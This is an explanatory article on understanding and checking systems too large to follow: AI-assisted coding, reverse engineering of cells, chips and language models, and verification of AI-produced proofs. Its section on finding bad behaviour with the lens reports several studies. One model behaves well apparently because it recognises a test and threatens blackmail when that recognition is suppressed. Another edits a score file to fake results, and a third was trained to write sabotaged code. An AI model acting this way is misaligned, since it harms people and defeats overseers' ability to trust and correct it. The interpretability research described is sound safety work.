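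The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out what caused them.

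They also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
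| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as those who had no AI. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later test scores. In that trial too, people who used it to explain ideas gained the most, while those who used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant.

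The quiz measured what people learned about an unfamiliar tool in about an hour, not how well an expert can review code in a system she knows. The assistant was also an older, chat-based one. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with newer agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but they didn't test this.

### Whether anyone has to read it all

Some companies have concluded that people don't need to read the code. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review. But guidelines from the Debian project and from OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every change. The case for reading less code relies on tests, types and modular design.

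A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A computer can repeat the test after every change, so tests are very good at catching changes that break something that used to work. Types label each value as a number, a date, a piece of text and so on, and the computer rejects a program that mixes them up. This check covers every possible run, including those nobody thought to test.

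Modular design reduces the amount of code a programmer has to read. Suppose a program has 200 modules of 1,000 lines each, and each module uses five others. To change one module, a programmer could read its 1,000 lines and a 20-line description of each of the five it uses, which is 1,100 lines instead of 200,000. This works as long as the descriptions mention everything that matters. Parnas found that programmers can choose good modules for a kind of system they have built before, but tend to overlook difficult design decisions when the problem is new.

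The three methods catch different faults. These are some that might occur in an online shop's program:

| Fault | Types | Tests of single modules | Tests of the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds a customer's name to a price | Catch it | Usually catch it | Usually catch it |
| It charges for delivery twice on every order | Miss it | Catch it if one module works out the total | Catch it |
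| One module counts boxes and another counts single items | Miss it if both are plain numbers | Miss it | Catch it if a test orders a boxed item |
| It sells the last item to two people who order at the same instant | Miss it | Miss it | Usually miss it |
| It correctly applies a discount that the manager never intended | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |

A programmer could catch the third fault by giving boxes and items separate types, but she would have to think of the confusion first. No check against the written instructions can catch the last fault, because the instructions are wrong, so someone has to know what the shop wants. Parnas pointed out that a mathematical proof has the same limit, since it shows only that the program does what its specification requires. Tests that AI writes along with the code can have a related weakness. Some of Newman's interviewees had seen tests that checked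 nothing useful or merely matched what the code already did.

For most software the reply is still right. Nobody reads 200,000 lines before using a program, and users put up with occasional faults that programmers fix later. The reply is much weaker when the first failure would be a disaster, as in Parnas's example, or when an attacker is deliberately looking for the rare input that causes a failure. Random tests will probably miss such an input, just as simulated runs can miss a plan's rare disasters.

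The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, is a well-known example. To check a connection, one computer could send another a short message, state the message's length and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the actual one. An attacker could send a single letter, claim that it was 60,000 letters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords. A test with a correct length would have passed, and type checking didn't catch the flaw because an incorrect length is still a number.

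Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, and a colleague of the programmer who introduced the flaw reviewed the change before accepting it. Yet the flaw remained in OpenSSL's releases from March 2012 until April 2014, when the project fixed it after Google and the security company Codenomicon independently found it. By one estimate, about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Canada's tax agency closed its online services to the public and reported that someone had used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers.

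## Reverse engineering: what taking cells, chips and AI models apart has shown

Biologists have to work out what a living cell does by studying its parts, because they can't read its code or ask the people who wrote it, as programmers can with OpenSSL. Researchers who study AI models have a similar problem, because a computer sets the billions of numbers inside a model during training and nobody writes down what each one is for. To find out whether studying parts leads to understanding, a few people have tried it on machines that engineers already understood, some in thought experiments and some in practice.

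### A broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik wrote that his field, the study of how cells kill themselves, was producing about 10,000 papers a year, yet biologists seemed to understand less as they learned more facts. His school mathematics teacher had advised testing a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio his wife had brought from Russia. The radio had about a hundred parts, and the biologists would know only that it was a box that should play music.

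They would buy many identical working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time. Somebody would find a wire whose removal silenced the radio, and the long metal rod at the end of it would become known as the Most Important Component. Another laboratory would find that a graphite object mattered instead. Some radios would need the rod and others, apparently identical, would need the graphite. The laboratories would argue until somebody found the switch that determined which one the radio used.

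This work would let them replace a part that had visibly burnt out. It wouldn't help if several adjustable parts were badly set, because a badly set part looks the same as a well-set one and has the same connections. Suppose a radio has six adjustable parts with ten positions each, giving a million combinations. An engineer who knows what each part does can measure the signal after each stage and set the parts one by one, trying at most 60 positions.

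Lazebnik thought the engineer's advantage was a better language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives a quantity for each part, so an engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do. A biologist's diagram is typically too vague to calculate with, because it puts the protein being studied in the middle and joins it to everything else with arrows.

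Lazebnik's essay is a parody, and no biologists tried to repair the radio. He argues plausibly that people can remove parts and list connections for years without learning what they need for a repair, but the argument depends on his assumptions about how the biologists would behave.

### A processor with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real version of this test on the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had removed the casing from such chips, photographed the circuits and traced how all 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, were connected, then written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as if they were an animal's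 behaviours.

They knew what a good explanation would look like, because students of computing learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The unit that adds consists of one-digit adders, each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording applied seven standard methods of brain research to see whether any of them led towards this description:

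| Method | What they found | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disable each transistor in turn | About 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one | No transistor belongs to a particular game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the screen | A few followed brightness closely | None of the five examples controls brightness directly |
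| Look for transistors that switch together | Almost no link between pairs, but clear coordination in larger groups | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern, which also occurs in brains |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences and some false ones | The results don't explain what the regions do |
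| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip computes |

The second method resembles what Lazebnik's biologists did to their radios, and it can mislead. Suppose a faulty transistor stops the adder from carrying into the eighth binary digit, which stands for 128. The chip still adds 60 and 50 correctly, but 70 plus 60 comes out as 2. A game that needs only small sums while starting up will start normally, but one that needs a larger sum may fail. If only Donkey Kong fails, a researcher who didn't know about adders might conclude that the transistor is specific to that game.

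Granger causality, a method that tests whether adding region A's past to region B's own improves a forecast of B, gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. Jonas and Kording correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results. But in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Without the chip's design, they couldn't have told which findings were right.

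Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the easiest results to interpret. To recognise the clock, they relied on comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and a neuroscientist has no such list for the brain.

People can still understand the chip, since a small team designed it and students learn how it works. Jonas and Kording used fairly old methods and watched only the first seconds of each game. They thought they would have learned more if they had made the chip repeat one operation while they disabled its parts, or if they had known in advance that it contained adders and searched for them. They also warned against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain, which is noisier and works in parallel. But most of the differences they list should have made the chip easier to analyse than a brain.

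Throughout the study, the researchers had a simulator that reproduced the state of every transistor. They could have used it to predict the chip's behaviour perfectly without being able to explain any of it.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The wiring diagram was enough for a perfect simulation of the chip because every transistor follows the same known rule. Biologists also have a wiring diagram for the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but its neurons are less uniform. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the connections of all 302 neurons in 1986, after years of tracing them through electron microscope images. Researchers used the diagram, along with experiments that killed single neurons with a laser, to help find the cells that make a worm back away from a touch on the head.

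The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, or reliably show which connections excite and which inhibit. Even in a circuit with only ten connections, not knowing this leaves 1,024 possibilities. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues reported switching on neurons in the worm's head with light, one at a time, and recording how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to.

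The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. A complete list of parts and connections was therefore a good guide to where to look, but researchers still had to measure what the connections did.

### The smallest genome

Another way to make a living thing easier to understand is to remove as much of it as possible. Scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute started from a bacterium with 901 genes, disabled genes at random by inserting DNA into them, and kept the ones the bacterium needed. In 2016, they published JCVI-syn3.0, a cell with 473 genes. It divides about every three hours in a rich broth, compared with every hour for its wild relative.

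They could not say exactly what 149 of those 473 genes did. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, explain that for 84 of them researchers knew the general kind of job, such as a class of chemical reaction, and that the other 65 or so were a complete mystery. Later counts are lower:

| Count published | Cell | Genes with unclear functions |
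|---|---|---|
| 2016 | syn3.0 | 149 of all 473 |
| 2019 | syn3A, a close relative | 91 of the 452 that code for proteins |
| August 2026 | syn3.0 | 56 of the 438 that code for proteins, or about 42 after the new predictions |

The 2019 figure comes from *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*. These counts follow different rules, and the latest excludes genes whose general function was known. It is fairer to compare the 65 genes whose function was completely unknown in 2016 with the roughly 42 that remain, a drop of about a third in ten years.

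Mushegian and colleagues made their predictions by using computers to compare the mystery proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of proteins that biologists already understood. One protein looks like a transporter that carries sugar through the cell's membrane. That would explain how the cell takes in certain sugars that it has genes to process but had no known way to import. But the protein might carry building blocks for DNA instead, and only a laboratory experiment can show which. Several other proteins resemble bacterial toxins or their antidotes, and some of these seem to have lost the part that does the chemical work. It is unclear why a cell stripped down to its essentials would need a disabled toxin.

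Biologists know that nearly every gene in syn3.0 matters, because the cell dies or grows more slowly without it. But as with the transistors, this doesn't reveal what the gene does.

Ordinary organisms have more unexplained genes. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* (2026) reports that about 1,600 genes (34%) in a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, one of the most studied organisms, have no experimental evidence of their function. *PomBase in 2026* lists 616 of fission yeast's 5,058 protein-coding genes (12%) as having no known role. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean the yeast is better understood, because its genes can be counted as known on evidence other than experiments.

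### What made the successes possible

Experiments that break parts can work very well in the right conditions. Around 1960, François Jacob and Jacques Monod studied how *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose, a sugar, only when lactose is present. Some mutants made the enzymes all the time. Jacob and Monod gave these mutants a second, healthy copy of the relevant DNA. This restored normal control in one kind of mutant, but in another, the enzyme genes next to the damage stayed on.

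They concluded that the first kind of mutant could no longer make a substance that moves through the cell and switches the enzymes off. A healthy copy could supply that substance. The second kind had lost the site on the DNA where the substance acts, and a healthy site elsewhere couldn't replace it. Their method succeeded because they studied one behaviour that they could turn on and off with sugar, and because they could use the second copy to tell two explanations apart. Jonas and Kording had no such control over what their chip did.

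More recently, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) succeeded in simulating a whole cell, syn3A, which is syn3.0 with a few genes restored. The simulation follows the cell in space and time for about 100 minutes as it copies its DNA, makes proteins, processes food, grows and divides. Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work, told the Illinois News Bureau that the model predicts many of the cell's properties at the same time.

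The cell's small genome and years of measurement made this feasible. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes an earlier simulation of the same cell. That simulation used electron microscope images for the cell's shape and a map of its chemistry in which evidence supported 98% of the enzyme reactions. For the new simulation, the team used fluorescence images to constrain how the cell grows. The University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* says the researchers repeatedly checked the simulation against experiments and refined it.

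This is close to the quantitative description Lazebnik wanted in 2002, but the simulation's success doesn't mean biologists can explain every part of the cell. A simulation can include a protein whose function is unknown by producing it at the measured rate and giving it some space, but it can't then predict what would happen if that protein stopped working. The team also built some measured behaviour into the model, so matching those measurements doesn't test it.

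### Tracing the steps behind an AI model's answer

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. It processes each token in a series of layers containing simple units called neurons. A single neuron is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, dealt with this by analysing a more readable substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Their method has five steps:

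1. They train a replacement model to imitate most of the original's neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. For one chosen prompt, they add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they indicate how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without explaining them.
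3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. An attribution graph shows these contributions as lines between features.
4. They remove the features that contribute little and group similar ones by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, weaken or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas step did affect the answer.

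In another case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, though the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

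Reverse engineering can also show that a model's own account of its work is wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. A supervisor who relied on that explanation would be wrong about the process even though the answer was right.

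Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers say their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind answers to simple questions.

The work also takes time. With training, a person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and see the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing that picture takes longer. According to Anthropic's summary, the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. If every attempt takes two hours and one in four succeeds, each satisfying explanation takes eight hours on average, so someone working full time could produce about five a week. Each one explains a single response to a single prompt and leaves the model's responses to other prompts unexamined.

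For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and an inspection would find that mechanism 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the model contains the mechanism falls only to about 7.7%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 1.1%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one, which is a large part of the difficulty.

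### Reading words the model hasn't written

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a faster way to look inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ of the model, they calculate

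*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *E*[∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>].

*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the list of numbers representing the model's activity in that layer at token *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> is the corresponding list in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list changes the second. *E* is the average over many positions in a thousand sample texts. The researchers multiplied a layer's activity by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applied the step the model normally uses to choose its next token. This gave a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and they read the tokens with the highest scores.

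They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. A pattern might lead to a word in one text for a reason peculiar to that text, so the lens averages over many texts to pick out patterns that would lead to the word in general. The "J-space" is the part of the model's activity that a small number of these patterns can describe.

In one experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-space partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers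 changed to the correct ones for China, so several processes must have been using the same pattern.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents at every point, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. They also gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French, but still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to.

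The J-space holds few enough ideas at one time for a person to read them. The lens finds about 25 active concepts, but many are aspects of the same thing. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes further analysis that found one or two coherent ideas in each layer and about six in total. Six isn't far above the three to five items that people can keep in mind, though the two numbers come from very different measurements. But the lens produces a list for every layer at every token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 50 layers would have 50,000 lists.

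### Using the lens to find bad behaviour

Anthropic's researchers used the lens on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive in this test. But before it wrote anything, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" as well as "leverage" and "blackmail". When the researchers suppressed the patterns related to recognising a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had therefore depended at least partly on signs that the situation wasn't real, which nobody could have learned from its answers.

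In a different test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it typed the false figures. The researchers also examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Its J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of responses to ordinary requests, even when the code looked unremarkable.

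Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to change a model's behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing the patterns for those words largely reversed the improvement. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation, because the researchers predicted how to change the model and the change worked.

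Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing similar research at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. In his part of the commentary, he expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what might be going on in a model, but also to miss some important things and raise many false alarms. He also points out that a concept used by only one mechanism may not have a shared pattern.

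In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It might also miss harmful behaviour that a model has practised thoroughly enough to carry out without the J-space. In the Spanish experiment, Claude could continue the passage without using the J-space to identify the language. The sabotage example is only partly reassuring, because researchers planted that behaviour deliberately, and a fault that arises by accident may leave weaker traces.

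### How far the comparison with biology holds

Lindsey and colleagues compare training a model to evolution. In both, a simple process repeated many times produces intricate mechanisms that nobody designed. The comparison fits their results fairly well. Almost every prompt they examined involved several mechanisms working at once, as with the two routes from Dallas to Austin, and engineers usually avoid such overlap.

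An essay on AI policy in Hyperdimensional concludes from this likeness that nobody may ever be able to explain such systems fully, even though researchers can measure everything inside them. It relies on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which means that there is no quicker way to find out what a system will do than to run it.

But the 6502 is a counterexample to the strong version of this argument. Engineers can explain how the processor works and repair its design, even though no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do on it without running the program. Irreducibility limits exact prediction more than explanation. It also allows rough predictions, and according to the essay, engineers will probably make AI models fairly predictable. The essay's more modest claim, that rules requiring a perfect explanation of a model are unlikely to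 last, seems right on present evidence.

AI models are much easier to experiment on than living things. A researcher can copy a model exactly, record every number in it, change one thing and run it again on the same input. Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping one concept for another essentially "remains a dream for neuroscience", since nobody can do it so cleanly in a brain. Jonas and Kording had the same freedom with their chip but didn't get far. The AI researchers have done better partly because they alter features or concepts instead of single neurons, and partly because they can isolate one step by choosing the prompt. For example, changing Dallas to Oakland changes the state but keeps the rest of the question the same.

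The greatest disadvantage for researchers studying language models, compared with Jonas and Kording, is that nobody has the model's design to check their findings against. Researchers can partly make up for this by testing their tools on models with a known fault, such as the one trained to sabotage code. These tests show whether a tool finds that fault, but not how many unknown faults it misses.

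AI models also change faster than the animals biologists study. Today's laboratory worms have essentially the same nervous system as the one White and Brenner mapped, so forty years of findings have accumulated about the same animal. Anthropic's two studies came out about 15 months apart and dealt with different models. The second also used a different main tool, as Lindsey and colleagues had predicted.

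Some findings do carry over from one model to another. Anthropic's researchers found rhymes planned in advance in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and a later Claude model, and Nanda's results suggest that the J-space isn't peculiar to one company's models. Such general facts may last, as the basic facts of cell biology do. A detailed map probably won't, because its features belong to a particular model and researchers have to train a new replacement model for the next one. The Jacobian lens takes much less work to rebuild, and Nanda reports that it works well with as few as ten sample texts of 128 tokens each. People still have to interpret what the lens finds in each new model, which takes longer than rebuilding it.

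## Checking work that is too large to follow: proofs, debate and assisted review

Researchers who reverse-engineer an AI model usually have no design to check their explanation against. In other kinds of work, the author can provide a certificate, which is evidence that lets a weak checker confirm a result without having to find it again. A completed jigsaw is its own certificate, and the traveller's four arrival times were a certificate for her plan. In 2026, AI systems helped produce mathematical results whose certificates ranged from a few lines of arithmetic to 17 million lines of code.

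### A certificate that fits on a page

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, implied that points far apart would then land in different places too.

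In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had worked out with the AI model Claude Fable. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The three results are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so these two distant points go to the same place.

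A checker must also confirm that the determinant is never zero. Working it out takes longer but needs only routine algebra, and the result is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with Isabelle, a proof-checking program, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel, but the map has at most 360 coefficients to adjust.

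Doing this arithmetic doesn't show why such a map exists. Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and Terence Tao gave his own version in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). His explanation starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. The product (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) can come from three such pairs, depending on which bracket is the linear one, so three inputs give the same output. But if the product changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and it is still clear which root belonged to the linear expression. Nearby inputs therefore give different outputs. The remaining step was to find a set of these pairs that three ordinary coordinates can describe. Tao showed by calculation that one choice works, but had no fully satisfying reason why it does.

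### What a proof checker guarantees

Few results have such a short certificate. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took hundreds of pages and extensive computing. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on it but could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

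How well a proof is written has also become a worse guide to its quality, because AI arguments look convincing whether they're right or wrong. Tao told Live Science, for *'Proof by intimidation'*, that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, which warned their readers.

Lean, a programming language Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research, treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. Checking a proof is therefore a far stricter version of the check that stops an online shop's program from adding a name to a price. A small part of Lean, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in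 another.

Alpöge used Lean for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He and Claude found the proof in November 2026 and released it as 17,374,215 lines of code. Someone reading a line a second without sleeping would need 201 days. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. A day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their statement, which IT之家 printed in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), lists four checks:

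| What might have been wrong | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Relied on Mathlib's statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves a different statement | Compared its theorem with Mathlib's, using two separate tools |
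| A step is invalid | Ran several checkers, in different programming languages, on the exported proof |

A flaw in Lean's logic could cause all the checkers to make the same mistake. But two of them come with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

A checker can also mislead people who don't look at what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of that theorem. One of Lean's functions extracts part of a text. If the part starts far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The researchers used an optional Lean command, which accepts a compiled program's output as fact, to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. In standard logic, every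 statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was working correctly, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra axiom for the compiled result, which would have warned anyone who read it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The remaining risk is that someone formalised the wrong statement. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, said that people have to be careful that Lean is proving what they want it to prove. Ordinary-looking symbols can have unexpected meanings. For example, 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so Lean can prove that a number minus a larger number equals zero. One safeguard is for two people to formalise a statement separately. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *redux stochastic natural latent implies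 deterministic*, a reader who had independently formalised the same conjecture needed only a little extra code to make the author's AI-written proof work for his version.

A theorem can also be weaker than its announcement. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of a well-known prize problem in physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI's Lean code proves only that some limit exists, without establishing the limit's main properties, and that the official description of the problem excludes such a proof. Lean can't settle that dispute, because both sides could accept every line of the code.

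### Correct proofs that few people understand

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes/no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), two implementations of Lean checked the four final theorems. The check did not cover the accompanying paper or an earlier result by other people that one of the theorems depends on.

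Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, wrote that he considered the proof correct but didn't fully understand it (UA.News, *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*). Other experts had gone through the proof and could explain it. Four of them had proved a special case in August, so they already knew much of the background.

For other AI proofs, such an explanation is taking longer. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids, in a 166-page proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned very little from it. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners. They call solving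 problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, so on their view a proof that nobody can follow does not achieve the goal. They add that understanding takes time and conversation between people.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, has a proof thousands of pages long, which no individual can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting an AI proof may take a community of mathematicians. This is a fair point about individuals, but the people who wrote the classification proof each understood their own part, whereas nobody has yet understood every part of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge said he was releasing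 that proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

Some early attempts to make long proofs easier to follow are encouraging. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł took a few weeks to condense the argument of a 49-page OpenAI paper on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis into half a page. Michael Rubinstein has written a guide to the full proof with help from AI. Its second version is 265 pages long, and a central step still rests on 13 assumptions that the guide doesn't prove.

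Formalising a proof can also help people to understand it. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his proofs, so Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using the program as a guide, though they started from an argument that a person had written. The Next Web reports in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that Claude agents formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, but that Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to do the same, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

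### Debate as a walk down one path

A proof checker needs every step of an argument in writing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions where nobody can write out every step. Two AI systems give opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. Both systems are trained to win. The hope is that if one lies, the other will narrow the dispute to a point small enough for the judge to settle.

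Suppose that a contingency plan has three chance nodes on every path, each with two equally likely outcomes, so there are eight possible endings. The plan's true average score is 50, but a debater called Alice claims it is 60. She must give an average for each half of the tree, and her two figures must average 60. At least one must be too high, because the true figures average 50. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half that she has exaggerated more, and she splits that half in the same way:

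| Round | Alice's claim | Her figures for the halves | True figures | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
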